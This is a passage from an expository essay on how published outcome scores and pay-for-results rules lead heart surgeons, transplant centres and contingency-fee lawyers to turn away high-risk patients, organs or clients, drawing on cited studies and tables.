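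Chassin and co-workers answered that the first report came out in December 1990, nearly two years into the supposed "after" period. The clinic's 482 New York patients were also only 0.65% of all New Yorkers who had a bypass in those years, and their predicted risk changed little once the reports appeared. Peterson and co-workers found that the share of New York's Medicare bypass patients who left the state fell from 12.5–14.3% a year in 1987–1989 to 11.3% in 1992. The Cleveland figures are therefore weak evidence that surgeons across the state refused patients, although a small number of very sick patients may have had to travel.

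Researchers elsewhere also found little sign of widespread refusal. California began publishing hospitals' bypass results under a new programme in 2003. The average predicted death rate barely changed, from 3.06% that year to 3.05% in 2006, while the actual rate fell from 2.90% to 2.22%. In north-west England, Ben Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 bypass patients between 1997 and 2005, when hospitals' and surgeons' results became public. The share of high-risk patients rose from 15.4% to 18.2%, and actual deaths fell even as predicted deaths rose.

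Both studies covered only people who had the operation. The number of bypass operations in California fell by 26.5% over the same three years, and the surgical figures do not show what happened to patients who might otherwise have had one. In England, an ageing population could have raised the average risk even if surgeons refused some of the sickest candidates. Both studies are therefore evidence against large changes in who received surgery, but they are less useful for detecting a few refusals per surgeon.

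Averages can also hide a change in which groups receive surgery. Rachel Werner and co-workers found that after the report cards, the gap between white and Black patients' use of bypass surgery widened by 2 percentage points in New York relative to comparison states, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points. Surgeons may have treated race as a sign of risk that the state's model did not capture, but the figures do not establish their reasons.

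### What surgeons admit

In a survey of New York heart surgeons by Joshua Burack and colleagues, 67% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of the possible effect on their published results. They were less likely to refuse equally risky patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, because the state did not publish deaths from surgery for that condition. General caution is therefore a poor explanation for the refusals. Surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 cases a year were more likely to refuse.

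In Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein's survey of Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on very sick patients, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. Many surgeons distrust the reports, which gives them a motive to exaggerate the damage. The cardiologists were describing other people's refusals, so their answers give the surgeons' account some support.

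The surveys and the hospital records can be reconciled because a few refusals have little effect on averages. A surgeon who does 150 bypass operations a year and refuses two patients has changed about 1% of the caseload. If a colleague accepts both patients, the statewide average doesn't change. The refusal may still matter a great deal to a patient who never finds another surgeon.

Surgeons may have stood to lose less business than they feared. In a survey of New York cardiologists by Hannan and co-workers, 62% said the report cards had no effect on which surgeons they recommended. In another survey, two decades after the first release, 71% said they had never discussed the reports with a patient. Chassin and co-workers found that patients did not move away from hospitals with high death rates, although Dana Mukamel and Alvin Mushlin found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained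 patients. But surgeons act on the losses they expect, and they may care about a bad public rating even if they lose no referrals.

### Stronger evidence from angioplasty

Cardiologists who perform angioplasty treat patients with a much wider range of risk. In New York between 2015 and 2017, Hannan and colleagues found that 0.37% of patients who had a planned angioplasty died within 30 days. Some patients were in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to supply the body with enough blood. The death rate was 23.6% for those whose shock responded to treatment, and 48.5% for those whose shock did not respond or whose brains had been damaged by lack of oxygen. These two groups made up 1.3% of patients and a third of all deaths.

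A cardiologist can therefore greatly improve a raw death rate by avoiding very few patients. Deaths are also a poor measure of the cardiologist's work. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, a root-cause analysis of 1,163 deaths, notes that recent research attributes most deaths after angioplasty to the patient's condition, and few directly to a complication of the procedure. Yet early angioplasty or surgery gives patients in shock their best chance of survival. In a survey of New York's angioplasty specialists, 79% said the report cards influenced whether they offered the procedure to high-risk patients.

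Karen Joynt and colleagues compared Medicare heart-attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty results, with those in seven states that did not. In 2010, patients in the reporting states had 18% lower odds of receiving angioplasty. The odds were 27% lower for patients with a completely blocked artery, the kind of heart attack for which rapid treatment matters most, and 21% lower for those in shock or cardiac arrest.

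Massachusetts started reporting during the study, so Joynt and co-workers also compared its patients with those in non-reporting states before and after the change. The odds of angioplasty were about the same before reporting began and 19% lower in Massachusetts afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 53% lower to 38% higher, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

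Stephen Waldo and co-workers compared heart-attack patients in Massachusetts and New York, which report outcomes publicly, with those in six nearby states between 2005 and 2011. The study covered 84,121 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015). The odds of angioplasty were 19% lower in the two reporting states. The researchers also compared the odds of dying in hospital.

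| Heart-attack patients | Odds of death in reporting states relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Received angioplasty | 0.71 |
| Did not receive angioplasty | 1.30 |
| All | 1.21 |

The last row suggests that cardiologists in the reporting states treated patients with better prospects while more people died overall. The first row alone would give the impression that publication had improved care. Shahian and colleagues find the evidence on bypass surgery unconvincing, but they call the excess deaths among untreated patients a compelling demonstration of harm.

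The evidence for fewer procedures is stronger than the evidence for more deaths. Waldo and co-workers had no figures from before New York began reporting, so some other difference between the states could explain the higher death rate. Joynt and co-workers found similar overall death rates in reporting and non-reporting states, but they studied only Medicare patients.

How hospitals behave after a bad rating is more direct evidence that they respond to publication. Between 2003 and 2010, Massachusetts identified four busy angioplasty hospitals as having unusually high death rates. James McCabe and colleagues found that the predicted death rate of patients at these hospitals then fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. The hospitals were probably treating less risky patients, since simply recording risk factors more fully would have raised the predicted rate. The fall was clearest among patients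 without shock or a completely blocked artery, perhaps because doctors have more discretion over whether to treat them.

Cardiologists in reporting states do get better results with the patients they treat. Matthew Cavender and colleagues examined 1.34 million angioplasties from 2009 to 2011 and found 20% lower odds of death in those states, although predicted death rates were almost the same in both groups of states. Better technique may explain part of this gap, and so may careful selection of patients by characteristics the register does not record. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews of public reporting on balance suggest that it reduces deaths, but that the studies vary too much for a firm conclusion.

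### When New York stopped counting patients in shock

In 2006 New York began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its published angioplasty death rates, first as a trial and permanently from 2008. If doctors had been avoiding these patients for fear of raising their published death rates, more of the patients should have been treated after the change.

Zimmet's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* summarizes McCabe and co-workers' comparison of 2002–2005 with 2006–2012. The share of New York's heart-attack patients in shock who received angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, these patients were 28% more likely to receive angioplasty than before in New York, and 9% more likely in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. In a press release quoted in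 Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016), Robert Yeh, one of McCabe's co-authors, said the drop in deaths suggests that the new policy "changed physician behavior and may have improved public health".

A second comparison is less favourable to that conclusion. Sripal Bangalore and colleagues matched 1,063 New York patients in shock with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish results. Healio (2016) reports the share of these patients who received angioplasty in each period.

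| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but Michigan's rose by almost 17 without any change in policy. A comparison with Michigan alone therefore shows no effect of the exclusion beyond a general increase in treatment. McCabe and co-workers' wider comparison suggests that the exclusion did have an effect, but the size of the estimate depends on which states are included. Massachusetts, one of their four comparison states, also published its results.

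Doctors may also have changed which patients they classified as in shock. Zimmet notes that Bangalore and co-workers found increased use of a heart-pressure test that could help a patient qualify for the exclusion, while use of the test was falling among heart-attack patients generally. If milder cases entered the group as a result, its death rate would have fallen without any improvement in care. Deaths among patients in shock also fell in the comparison states.

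New York later also excluded some patients in cardiac arrest. Their chance of receiving angioplasty, relative to similar patients elsewhere, did not change measurably after 2010. Doctors may doubt that a particular patient will qualify for an exclusion, or may hesitate for medical reasons unrelated to publication. New York's patients in shock were still less likely to receive angioplasty than those in other states throughout the period McCabe and co-workers studied, which fits either explanation.

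### Recent evidence and changes in who is named

In March 2025, Ashwin Nathan and co-workers published a national study of nearly 179,000 patients at 582 American hospitals between 2019 and 2023. All had a serious heart attack and a blocked artery that doctors had already seen on a scan of the heart's vessels. Nathan said in Penn LDI's *When Hospitals Get Busier, Black Patients Face Higher Death Risk* that 3.5% did not receive angioplasty. These patients were more likely to be older, female or Black, and to have other illnesses. The researchers estimate that treating them could have prevented more than 350 deaths.

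Nathan calls this evidence of risk avoidance. It shows that some patients who appeared suitable went untreated, but Nathan describes no comparison between places that publish results and places that don't. Patients' wishes and medical details missing from the register could explain some of the decisions not to treat. *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (2025), a study of one hospital group's register, still describes the reasons for lower treatment rates in reporting states as speculative.

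Governments and surgeons' societies have begun to change what they publish about individuals. New York decided to remove emergency angioplasty from its reports on named cardiologists, starting with the report on 2018–2021, but to keep it in its reports on hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* attributes the decision to the avoidance of high-risk patients and exaggerated records of patients' illnesses. The state still rates heart surgeons by name. Northwell advertised that one of its surgeons was the only one in New York with a significantly low adjusted death rate for bypass surgery performed alone in 2017–2019.

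In Britain, an inquiry into excess deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary led to calls to publish each surgeon's results. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) still lists the United Kingdom among the few countries that name surgeons. But the Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery, which represents the profession there, says in its *Unit and Outcome Data* that it no longer publishes individual results and now reports on whole hospital units.

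SCTS had defended publication in its 2016 *Statement on survey of Cardiothoracic surgeons*, citing a significant fall in deaths since 2003. But in a British survey of consultants, 58% opposed publishing individual results, and most of the trainees in *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* thought publication had made surgeons avoid risk.

The society had also developed a way for two consultants to share responsibility for the riskiest planned operations. They operate together, and the result counts towards the unit instead of either surgeon. They must agree to this before the day of the operation, and both must be present throughout, so a surgeon cannot reassign a death afterwards. SCTS introduced the arrangement so that patients who would benefit from high-risk surgery could still have it, and warned hospitals that their raw death rates might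 rise as a result.

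## Refusing organs and recipients at monitored transplant centres

Unlike heart surgeons, transplant centres choose among donor organs as well as patients. From 2007, an American centre could lose its Medicare funding if its patients did worse than expected. National records list the patients waiting for an organ and the kidneys each centre declines, so researchers can count some kinds of refusal that New York's surgical figures left out.

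### Patients and organs

A centre decides which patients to put on its waiting list and whether to accept each organ the national system offers for them. Ng (2024), in *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*, describes how this works for kidneys from dead donors. A kidney lasts only 24 to 36 hours, so the system contacts several centres at once and gives each an hour to answer. If a centre declines a kidney, the patient keeps their place in the queue, and the centre does not have to tell them that it declined.

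A transplant centre's choices of recipients and organs both affect how many of its patients are alive with a working organ a year later. A patient with heart disease is more likely to die whichever organ they receive, and a fatty liver is more likely to work poorly at first in any recipient. Declining a fatty liver may be good medicine if a better one is likely to arrive soon, but some patients die waiting.

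Adler and Axelrod (2016), in *Regulations' Impact on Donor and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation*, describe a conflict between two sets of rules. The national system offers livers first to the patients most likely to die without one, while Medicare judged centres on survival after the transplant. A death a month after a transplant therefore hurt a centre's score, but Medicare imposed no penalty for a high death rate on the waiting list.

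### What a flag could cost

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, set three tests for transplant centres in *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007). A centre failed if its deaths within a year of transplant were more than 3 above the expected number, more than 1.5 times that number, and higher than chance would readily explain (a one-sided p-value below 0.05). The same tests applied to failures of the transplanted organ, or graft. A centre with 10 expected deaths would fail at about 16, and one with 2 at about 6.

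The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the national data, calculated the expected numbers from patient and donor characteristics over two and a half years of transplants. Adler and Axelrod note that the data did not include the patient's heart condition or the amount of fat in a donated liver.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national system for sharing organs, already used the same three tests, but only to decide which centres to investigate, whereas Medicare used them to decide which to approve and pay. A centre could plead mitigating circumstances, but many appeals failed and led to expensive improvement agreements. Private insurers used similar data to choose centres, and doctors often referred far fewer patients to a centre that Medicare had cited. A flagged centre could therefore lose much of its work without refusing anyone,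 which makes the studies of flagged centres harder to interpret.

Centres had turned down organs before these rules existed. In 2005 CMS cited a hospital whose liver centre was accused of declining a large number of organs, and the hospital closed the centre.

### What flagged centres did

White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found that kidney centres that repeatedly failed to meet Medicare's conditions did 38% fewer transplants in 2011 than in 2006. Their use of expanded-criteria kidneys, which come from older or less healthy donors, fell by 55%. Centres that met the conditions did 6% more transplants.

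Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2014), in *Association between Kidney Transplant Center Performance and the Survival Benefit of Transplantation*, compared the registry's 2003 and 2010 reports for 217 kidney centres.

| Low evaluations received | Centres that did more transplants | Median change in transplants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | +22 |
| One or two | 60% | +9 |
| Three or more | 43% | −10 |

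Neither study shows that the flags made centres refuse patients. Poorly run centres might have shrunk anyway, and insurers and referring doctors may have sent their patients elsewhere. Schold and colleagues found a statistically significant link between low evaluations and volume only in the areas with the most competing centres, where patients could most easily go elsewhere. Lost referrals don't explain the especially large drop in expanded-criteria kidneys as well, which suggests the centres had also become choosier about organs.

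Kidney centres as a whole did not retreat from difficult cases. White and colleagues found that the predicted risk of graft failure rose nationally between 2001 and 2010, as recipients became older and heavier.

Some cited centres improved their results without shrinking. In *Kidney Transplant Volume and Outcomes Trends*, White, Zinsser and colleagues (2013) followed 15 kidney centres that had pleaded mitigating circumstances. At eight of them, volume fell from 525 transplants a year to 248, and graft failures above the expected number fell from 34.8 to 1.1. At the other seven, volume rose from 400 to 467, and excess failures fell from 15.3 to 3.0. Better care may explain part of both improvements, but so may luck, since Medicare cited these centres after an unusually bad period. Ng reports that a difference-in-differences study by Sarah Stith and Richard Hirth found no reduction in deaths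 after transplant once Medicare had flagged a centre.

Flagged centres also took more people off their waiting lists. *Wait List Removals and Transplant Rates Are Significantly Associated with Transplant Center Performance Oversight* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2016) covered 315,796 kidney candidates between 2007 and 2014. Centres with at least one low evaluation removed 68.0 patients per 1,000 patient-years as "too sick" or for "other" reasons, compared with 44.6 at centres with none. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the removal rate was 59% higher at centres with a low evaluation.

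The timing suggests that the evaluations contributed to the removals. At the low-rated centres, removals rose by 28.6 per 1,000 patient-years after a low evaluation, while the death rate among removed patients fell. Schold and colleagues infer that these centres were removing relatively healthy patients. However, the same figures could result if a centre responded to a bad report by updating a neglected waiting list and removing people who were no longer seeking a transplant.

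*Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity*, by Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues, examined 90,765 adults at 102 centres between 2002 and 2012. Comparing trends before and after the 2007 rules, the researchers found that removals for severe illness rose as soon as the rules took effect. One-year survival after a transplant rose from 86.6% to 88.5%, according to Pharmacy Times' *Sickest of Liver Transplant Patients Increasingly Excluded from Waiting Lists*, but the researchers did not find a significant improvement associated with the policy. Some patients become too ill for surgery, but KFF Health News' *Study Suggests Federal Standard May Be Thwarting Some Transplant Patients* reports the researchers' view that this does not explain the increase in removals. Because the rules covered every centre at once, there were no unaffected centres for comparison,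 and another national change in 2007 could have had the same effect.

### Refusals before any flag

Centres that fear being flagged have the most reason to be careful before it happens. Surgeons told Ng that their centres kept a running estimate of actual deaths divided by expected deaths, using the registry's published model. Ng reconstructed this ratio for each kidney offer from 2003 to 2012, excluding 2007, and compared acceptance before and after the rules among centres with similar ratios. The comparison group was centres with a ratio below 0.5, which had little reason to fear a flag. Ng used only the first two patients offered each donor's kidneys, because a centre further down the list might take earlier refusals as a sign of a bad kidney.

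Centres with a ratio just under the 1.5 threshold became 6.1 percentage points less likely to accept a kidney, a fall of 22%. Before the rules, acceptance had followed similar trends in the comparison group and the other centres, which is evidence that the rules caused the difference. The table gives Ng's estimates, in percentage points, for centres just below the threshold and for those doing slightly better than expected.

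| | Ratio of 0.9 to 1.0 | Ratio of 1.4 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patient and kidney | −1.1 | −4.7 |
| One low-risk, the other high-risk | −4.8 | −6.4 |
| High-risk patient and kidney | −5.8 | −8.6 |
| Smaller centres | −5.5 | −8.8 |
| Larger centres | −1.7 | −5.9 |

Small centres may have been more cautious because chance affects their ratios more. The threshold does not fully explain the overall fall, which was nearly 5 points at ratios of 1.0 to 1.1 but only 3.3 points at 1.3 to 1.4. Ng also quotes Lloyd Ratner, a senior doctor at Columbia's hospital in New York, who said in 2012 that "you can always find a reason to turn organs down" after a couple of bad outcomes.

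Ng found little change in the share of patients who died within a year of their first kidney offer. The share of kidneys that went unused was also fairly stable, so other centres probably transplanted many of the refused kidneys into patients further down the list. This suggests that the rules mainly changed who received a kidney.

One year may be too short to detect the harm, because dialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive for years. In Schold and colleagues' 2014 study, survival among patients who never received a transplant was 5 percentage points lower than among recipients at low-rated centres after one year, and 21 points lower after five. The gap is partly because healthier patients are more likely to get a transplant. But for most patients, a kidney from a low-rated centre was still much better than none. After adjustment, a transplant from a dead donor was associated with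 a 60% lower risk of death than staying on the list at low-rated centres, and a 76% lower risk at high-rated ones.

Competition may make transplant centres less cautious. Adler and Axelrod report that liver centres with several strong local rivals tend to treat sicker patients and accept riskier organs, because they need the transplant volume.

### Higher-risk kidneys and the score

Centres may have been wrong to think that using high-risk kidneys would harm their scores. Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality Reports*, examined 229 adult kidney programmes and their transplants between January 2012 and June 2014. They classed a kidney as high-risk if it was in the worst 15% on an index of donor characteristics such as age. These kidneys failed more often, but the difference disappeared after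 risk adjustment. Programmes that used many of them scored no worse than those that used few.

Snyder and colleagues then tested a proposal to flag a programme only if it also did badly on its lower-risk or its higher-risk transplants considered separately. The proposed rule flagged the same 30 programmes as the network's existing rule. All 30 had worse results than expected with lower-risk kidneys. A programme with normal results on those kidneys but twice the expected failure rate on high-risk ones would have had only an 11% chance of being flagged.

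They also estimated what would have happened if centres had transplanted the kidneys they discarded. They matched each discarded kidney to a transplanted one with a similar risk score and donor age, and assumed it would have done equally well. The programmes' scores hardly changed, and the old and new scores had a correlation of more than 0.98. This estimate is the least secure part of the study, because surgeons may have discarded a kidney for a damaged artery or another fault that the risk score does not record.

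Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for unrecorded risks. Schold and co-workers had earlier found that the difference between high-rated and low-rated centres was much the same when they compared pairs of kidneys from the same donor. This suggests that hidden differences between donors did not explain the ratings, but hidden differences between patients still could. Snyder and colleagues also used models that the registry had recently rebuilt, so their results do not show that centres were wrong to distrust the models used in 2007.

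Even an accurate risk adjustment may not reassure a surgeon. Suppose a centre has had 14 deaths where the model predicted 10, a ratio of 1.40, and is considering a patient with a 10% risk of death, which the model estimates correctly. If the patient lives, the ratio falls to 1.39. If the patient dies, it rises to 1.49. On average the transplant lowers the ratio very slightly, so a centre that cared only about its average score should go ahead, but a surgeon thinking about the one-in-ten chance of a death may refuse.

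Refusing also prevents the surgeon from discovering the mistake, since nobody can see how the refused kidney would have done in that patient. When a patient dies after a transplant, colleagues discuss the case and may blame the kidney, while the allowance for its risk is hard to see inside a statistical model. Ng attributes the preference for low-risk cases to imperfect risk adjustment, but a mistaken belief or simple caution would produce the same pattern. Snyder and colleagues found no statistical case for leaving high-risk kidneys out of the evaluations, but they accept that doing so might have the psychological effect of encouraging centres to use them.

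### Scoring access as well as survival

Chan and Roth (2026), in *Redesigning transplant and OPO center incentives*, write that judging centres mainly on one-year survival rewarded them for avoiding risk, which sometimes restricted access to transplants. In 2019 Medicare stopped requiring existing centres to meet the survival standard to keep their approval, but it still lists an outcome requirement for new programmes.

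The transplant network kept monitoring outcomes but changed its measures. In July 2022 it replaced one-year graft survival with one measure for the first 90 days and another for the rest of the year, which covers only grafts still working at 90 days (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics*). The network has since added measures of how often centres accept organs and how often their patients die before a transplant.

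With these additions, refusing an organ can hurt a centre's record, and so can a death on the waiting list. Centres can still respond by changing which cases count. A centre can raise its acceptance rate by taking more organs or by filtering out offers it would refuse. The filters may do some good, because an organ reaches a willing centre sooner. The measure of deaths before transplant counts only patients on the centre's list, so a centre worried about that measure has a reason not to list very sick patients.

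Medicare has gone further by paying hospitals to perform more transplants. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model began on 1 July 2025 and will run for six years. Open Minds' *Medicare Finalizes New IOTA Model To Improve Access To Kidney Transplants* reports that the model is compulsory for 103 kidney transplant hospitals in half of the country's organ-donation areas. Medicare scores each hospital on the number of transplants it performs, its acceptance of organ offers and the survival of its grafts.

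CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model* (2026) sets out the payment. A hospital that scores above 60 receives

(score − 60) ÷ 40 × $15,000

for each Medicare patient who gets a kidney. A score of 80 is therefore worth $7,500 a transplant, or $750,000 to a hospital that does 100 of them. Hospitals in a middle range neither receive nor owe anything, and those with low scores pay Medicare.

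In the first year Medicare did not adjust graft survival for risk, so a hospital could lose points by giving a difficult kidney to a frail patient, even if its care was good. From July 2026 Medicare adjusts for patient and donor characteristics, using a modified version of the registry's method. It also leaves out patients who receive another organ along with the kidney, and excludes hospitals that did fewer than 15 (previously 11) adult kidney transplants in any of the three baseline years.

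IOTA also requires a hospital to tell eligible Medicare patients how many times it has declined an organ for them, and to discuss with them at least every six months which kinds of organ to accept. Under the 2026 changes, a hospital that makes a patient inactive on its list must give the reason within 10 days and explain how to become active again.

About a third of the usable kidneys recovered each year are still never transplanted, according to AIR's *The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Evaluation* (2026). IOTA should provide better evidence than the 2007 rules did on whether payment can change that, because Medicare randomly chose half the hospitals to participate and kept the other half as a comparison group (UNOS, *IOTA Dashboard brings kidney transplant performance data into focus*). IOTA's first year ended only in June 2026, and patients who received kidneys that month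 will not have one-year results until June 2027.

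## Screening clients when lawyers are paid only for winning

An American injury lawyer on a contingency fee earns nothing from a lost case and most often takes a third of the client's recovery in a win. The lawyer also advances expenses such as experts' fees and generally bears them if the client recovers nothing, and so acts as a lender and an insurer as well as an advocate. According to Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, this arrangement finances about 96% of personal injury litigation in the United States. It lets people who could never pay by the hour bring a claim, provided that a lawyer thinks the claim is worth the money.

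### The lawyer's sum

Because a loss earns nothing, the general acceptance rule becomes simpler. The lawyer takes the case if

share × chance of winning × award if the client wins > cost of the work

Suppose the lawyer's share is one-third and each case costs $50,000 in time and expenses.

| Chance of winning | Award if the client wins | Average award | Lawyer's average fee | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
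| 90% | $30,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 | Refuse |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $66,700 | Accept |
| 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | Refuse |

The lawyer refuses two clients who would almost certainly win and accepts one who would probably lose. Merit matters, since a better chance of winning raises the fee, but so do the size of the award and the cost of the work. (A winning lawyer usually recovers expenses from the client's part of the award too, so these figures slightly understate the return.)

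The lawyer refuses the two claims for different reasons. The $30,000 claim would cost $50,000 to bring and recover only $27,000 on average, although a court case might still deter the defendant from injuring others. The $100,000 claim would recover more than it costs, but a third of the award would not cover the lawyer's work. A client with savings could hire a lawyer by the hour and come out $40,000 ahead on average. A client without savings would have to offer a contingency share of 56%, and Engstrom and Holland-Stergar note that judges seldom tolerate more than 50%. If a claim costs $50,000 to bring and has an average award between $50,000 and $150,000, it is worth more than it costs, but a lawyer paid a one-third share would lose money on it.

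### How many people lawyers turn away

In the 1990s the political scientist Herbert Kritzer surveyed about 500 Wisconsin lawyers who worked for contingency fees. *Think You Know Lawyers?* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 1997) reports that they accepted an average of 46% of the people who contacted them. They most often refused because the caller had no basis for a claim. Kritzer therefore describes these lawyers as gatekeepers, who spare defendants and courts many hopeless cases at no public expense.

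The 46% acceptance rate is an average across lawyers. A typical caller's chance of being accepted was probably lower, because lawyers who received more calls were more selective. Acceptance rates ranged from 52% in the least selective group to 10% in the most selective. For example, if one lawyer accepts 52% of 10 callers and another accepts 10% of 100, the average of their rates is 31%, but they accept only about 14% of all callers. However, a caller whom one lawyer refuses can try another.

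*The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2015) draws on a much larger set of records. It covers 124 firms, one of which advertised heavily and received roughly 517,000 calls over 23 years. That firm rejected 45% of callers during the first conversation, kept about 25,000 cases and referred some 260,000 to other firms. Its managing partner thought those firms accepted about a fifth of the referrals, which would mean that at most 15% of callers ended up with a lawyer. The callers' lack of strong cases may explain this low figure as much as the firms' selectiveness does. *Lawyers Seeking Clients, Clients Seeking Lawyers* (Krishnan and Kritzer, 1999) points out that television advertising attracts many people with weak cases or none.

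Lawyers may also have become choosier. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a recent national survey in which lawyers had turned away 53% of the injured people who approached them, compared with 22% in a similar survey in the late 1980s. Neither figure separates good claims from bad ones.

### Malpractice victims with small damages

Claims against doctors are expensive to prove, so lawyers paid only for winning can be expected to reject them most often. Shepherd (2014), in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, surveyed 259 lawyers who mainly represented malpractice victims, and 77% said they rejected more than 90% of the cases they screened. About half gave a financial reason as their main one, either insufficient damages (39%) or the complexity and expense of the claim (12%). Nearly all the others cited the merits of the claim, either unclear evidence of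 malpractice (29%) or doubt about whether it had caused the injury (19%).

Shepherd also asked lawyers for the smallest potential award for which they would take a case with a given chance of success. The first two columns below give the median answers, and the other columns apply the lawyer's calculation to those answers.

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable award | Average award | Average fee at one-third |
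|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | $237,500 | $79,200 |
| 51% | $500,000 | $255,000 | $85,000 |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $83,300 |

The lawyers wanted almost the same average fee whatever the chance of winning, as the rule predicts. The fee doesn't look extravagant beside the expenses they reported, which averaged about $58,000 for a case that settled and $97,000 for one that won before a jury. But about 13% said they would never take a case with a 51% chance of winning, whatever the damages, and 19% said the same of a 25% chance. The rule doesn't explain these lawyers, who may dislike risk or distrust their own estimates of a very large award.

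The survey is good evidence of how malpractice lawyers think about small claims, but weaker evidence of how many deserving people they refuse. Shepherd emailed 23,026 addresses, many out of date or belonging to other kinds of lawyer, so the response rate is unknown. The lawyers were describing their own decisions and had some reason to blame high costs and legal limits on damages. They also cannot know how many of the people they turned away had good claims, because finding out is a large part of the expense.

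Shepherd estimates that 95% of malpractice victims would find it extremely difficult to hire a lawyer unless their damages were much larger than is typical for their injury. This figure combines the lawyers' stated minimums with insurers' records of past payments, such as a median of $30,000 for a minor temporary injury from a badly performed procedure. Shepherd inferred it from lawyers' incentives and did not count people who looked for a lawyer and failed to find one.

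A lawyer's refusal probably ends most of these claims. Shepherd cites a study in which 34% of malpractice claimants with lawyers succeeded, compared with 5.5% of those without. But the gap is larger than the difference a lawyer makes, because lawyers had already picked the claims most likely to win.

### Claims from poor and rich neighbourhoods

Damages include lost earnings, so two people with the same injury can bring a lawyer very different fees. Shepherd argues that lawyers therefore disproportionately refuse women, children, older people and the poor. In *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, Helland and Klerman (2024) found evidence to the contrary.

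New York City's courts require contingency lawyers to file a statement when they close a case, even if it never reached court or the client recovered nothing. Helland and Klerman used statements from 2003 to 2013 to compare postal districts. On average, lawyers closed 3.55 cases a year for every 1,000 residents. For each additional $10,000 in a district's median household income, they closed 0.335 fewer, a drop of about 9%. Among cases that recovered more than $100,000, the drop was only about 2%.

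Helland and Klerman suggest that poorer people bring more claims because they suffer more injuries and because a small award is worth more of their time. They found the same pattern in malpractice claims, which fell by about 7% for each additional $10,000 of income. Earlier studies had found that richer people made more malpractice claims. Helland and Klerman could identify malpractice cases only when the insurer sold nothing but malpractice cover, and they offer no firm explanation for why their result differs.

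The New York figures are evidence against the idea that contingency fees shut poor people out of the courts. They don't measure whether lawyers refused poor people more often, because they leave out anyone whom every lawyer refused. Suppose that in a poor district 10 people look for a lawyer and 5 find one, while in a rich district of the same size 4 look and 3 find one. The poor district produces more claims, even though lawyers turned away half the people who asked there and only a quarter in the rich district. Helland and Klerman had no reliable count of injuries, so they could not rule this out. They also had incomes only for districts, so the claimants in a poor district could have been its better-off residents.

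New York's surgical death rates had the same gap. Dranove and colleagues avoided it by following everyone who had a heart attack. An equivalent study here would follow everyone with a similar injury, including those who never called a lawyer.

### Risky cases and sure ones

A surgeon worried about a published death rate tends to avoid risk, but the lawyer in the first table accepts a case with an 80% chance of failure. The lawyer can bear this risk by taking many cases, which Krishnan and Kritzer compare to a portfolio of risky investments. A lawyer with only the million-dollar case has an 80% chance of losing $50,000. With 20 such independent cases, the chance of losing money overall is about 21%, and with 100 it is about 8%. The client has only one case and cannot spread the risk, so the contingency fee moves it to someone better able to bear it.

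Firms depend on a few large wins. In Hyman and colleagues' study, the top 1% of paid cases brought in 54% of the fees at a Texas firm and 22% at an Illinois firm. But lawyers often reduced or waived their fee when the client recovered little, typically less than about $18,000. They may have done this out of concern for the client or in the hope of recommendations.

A firm can also choose only cases it is almost certain to win. The heavily advertised firm kept 851 of 21,403 claims for Social Security disability benefits, or 4%, and referred the rest elsewhere. It won 99% of the claims it kept. Asked how, the managing partner said that "we only took the cases we were absolutely sure we could win". The firm's success rate therefore mostly reflects how cautiously it chose cases. The referrals weren't necessarily bad for the clients, since a firm with lower costs can profit from a case that would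 lose another firm money.

### Settling too soon

A lawyer who accepts a case may still skimp on it. Suppose a defendant offers $300,000, and another $30,000 of the lawyer's time would raise the likely award to $360,000. The extra work would add $60,000, twice its cost, and the client would get $40,000 of that. But the lawyer would get only $20,000, a third of the gain, and so does better to recommend the offer.

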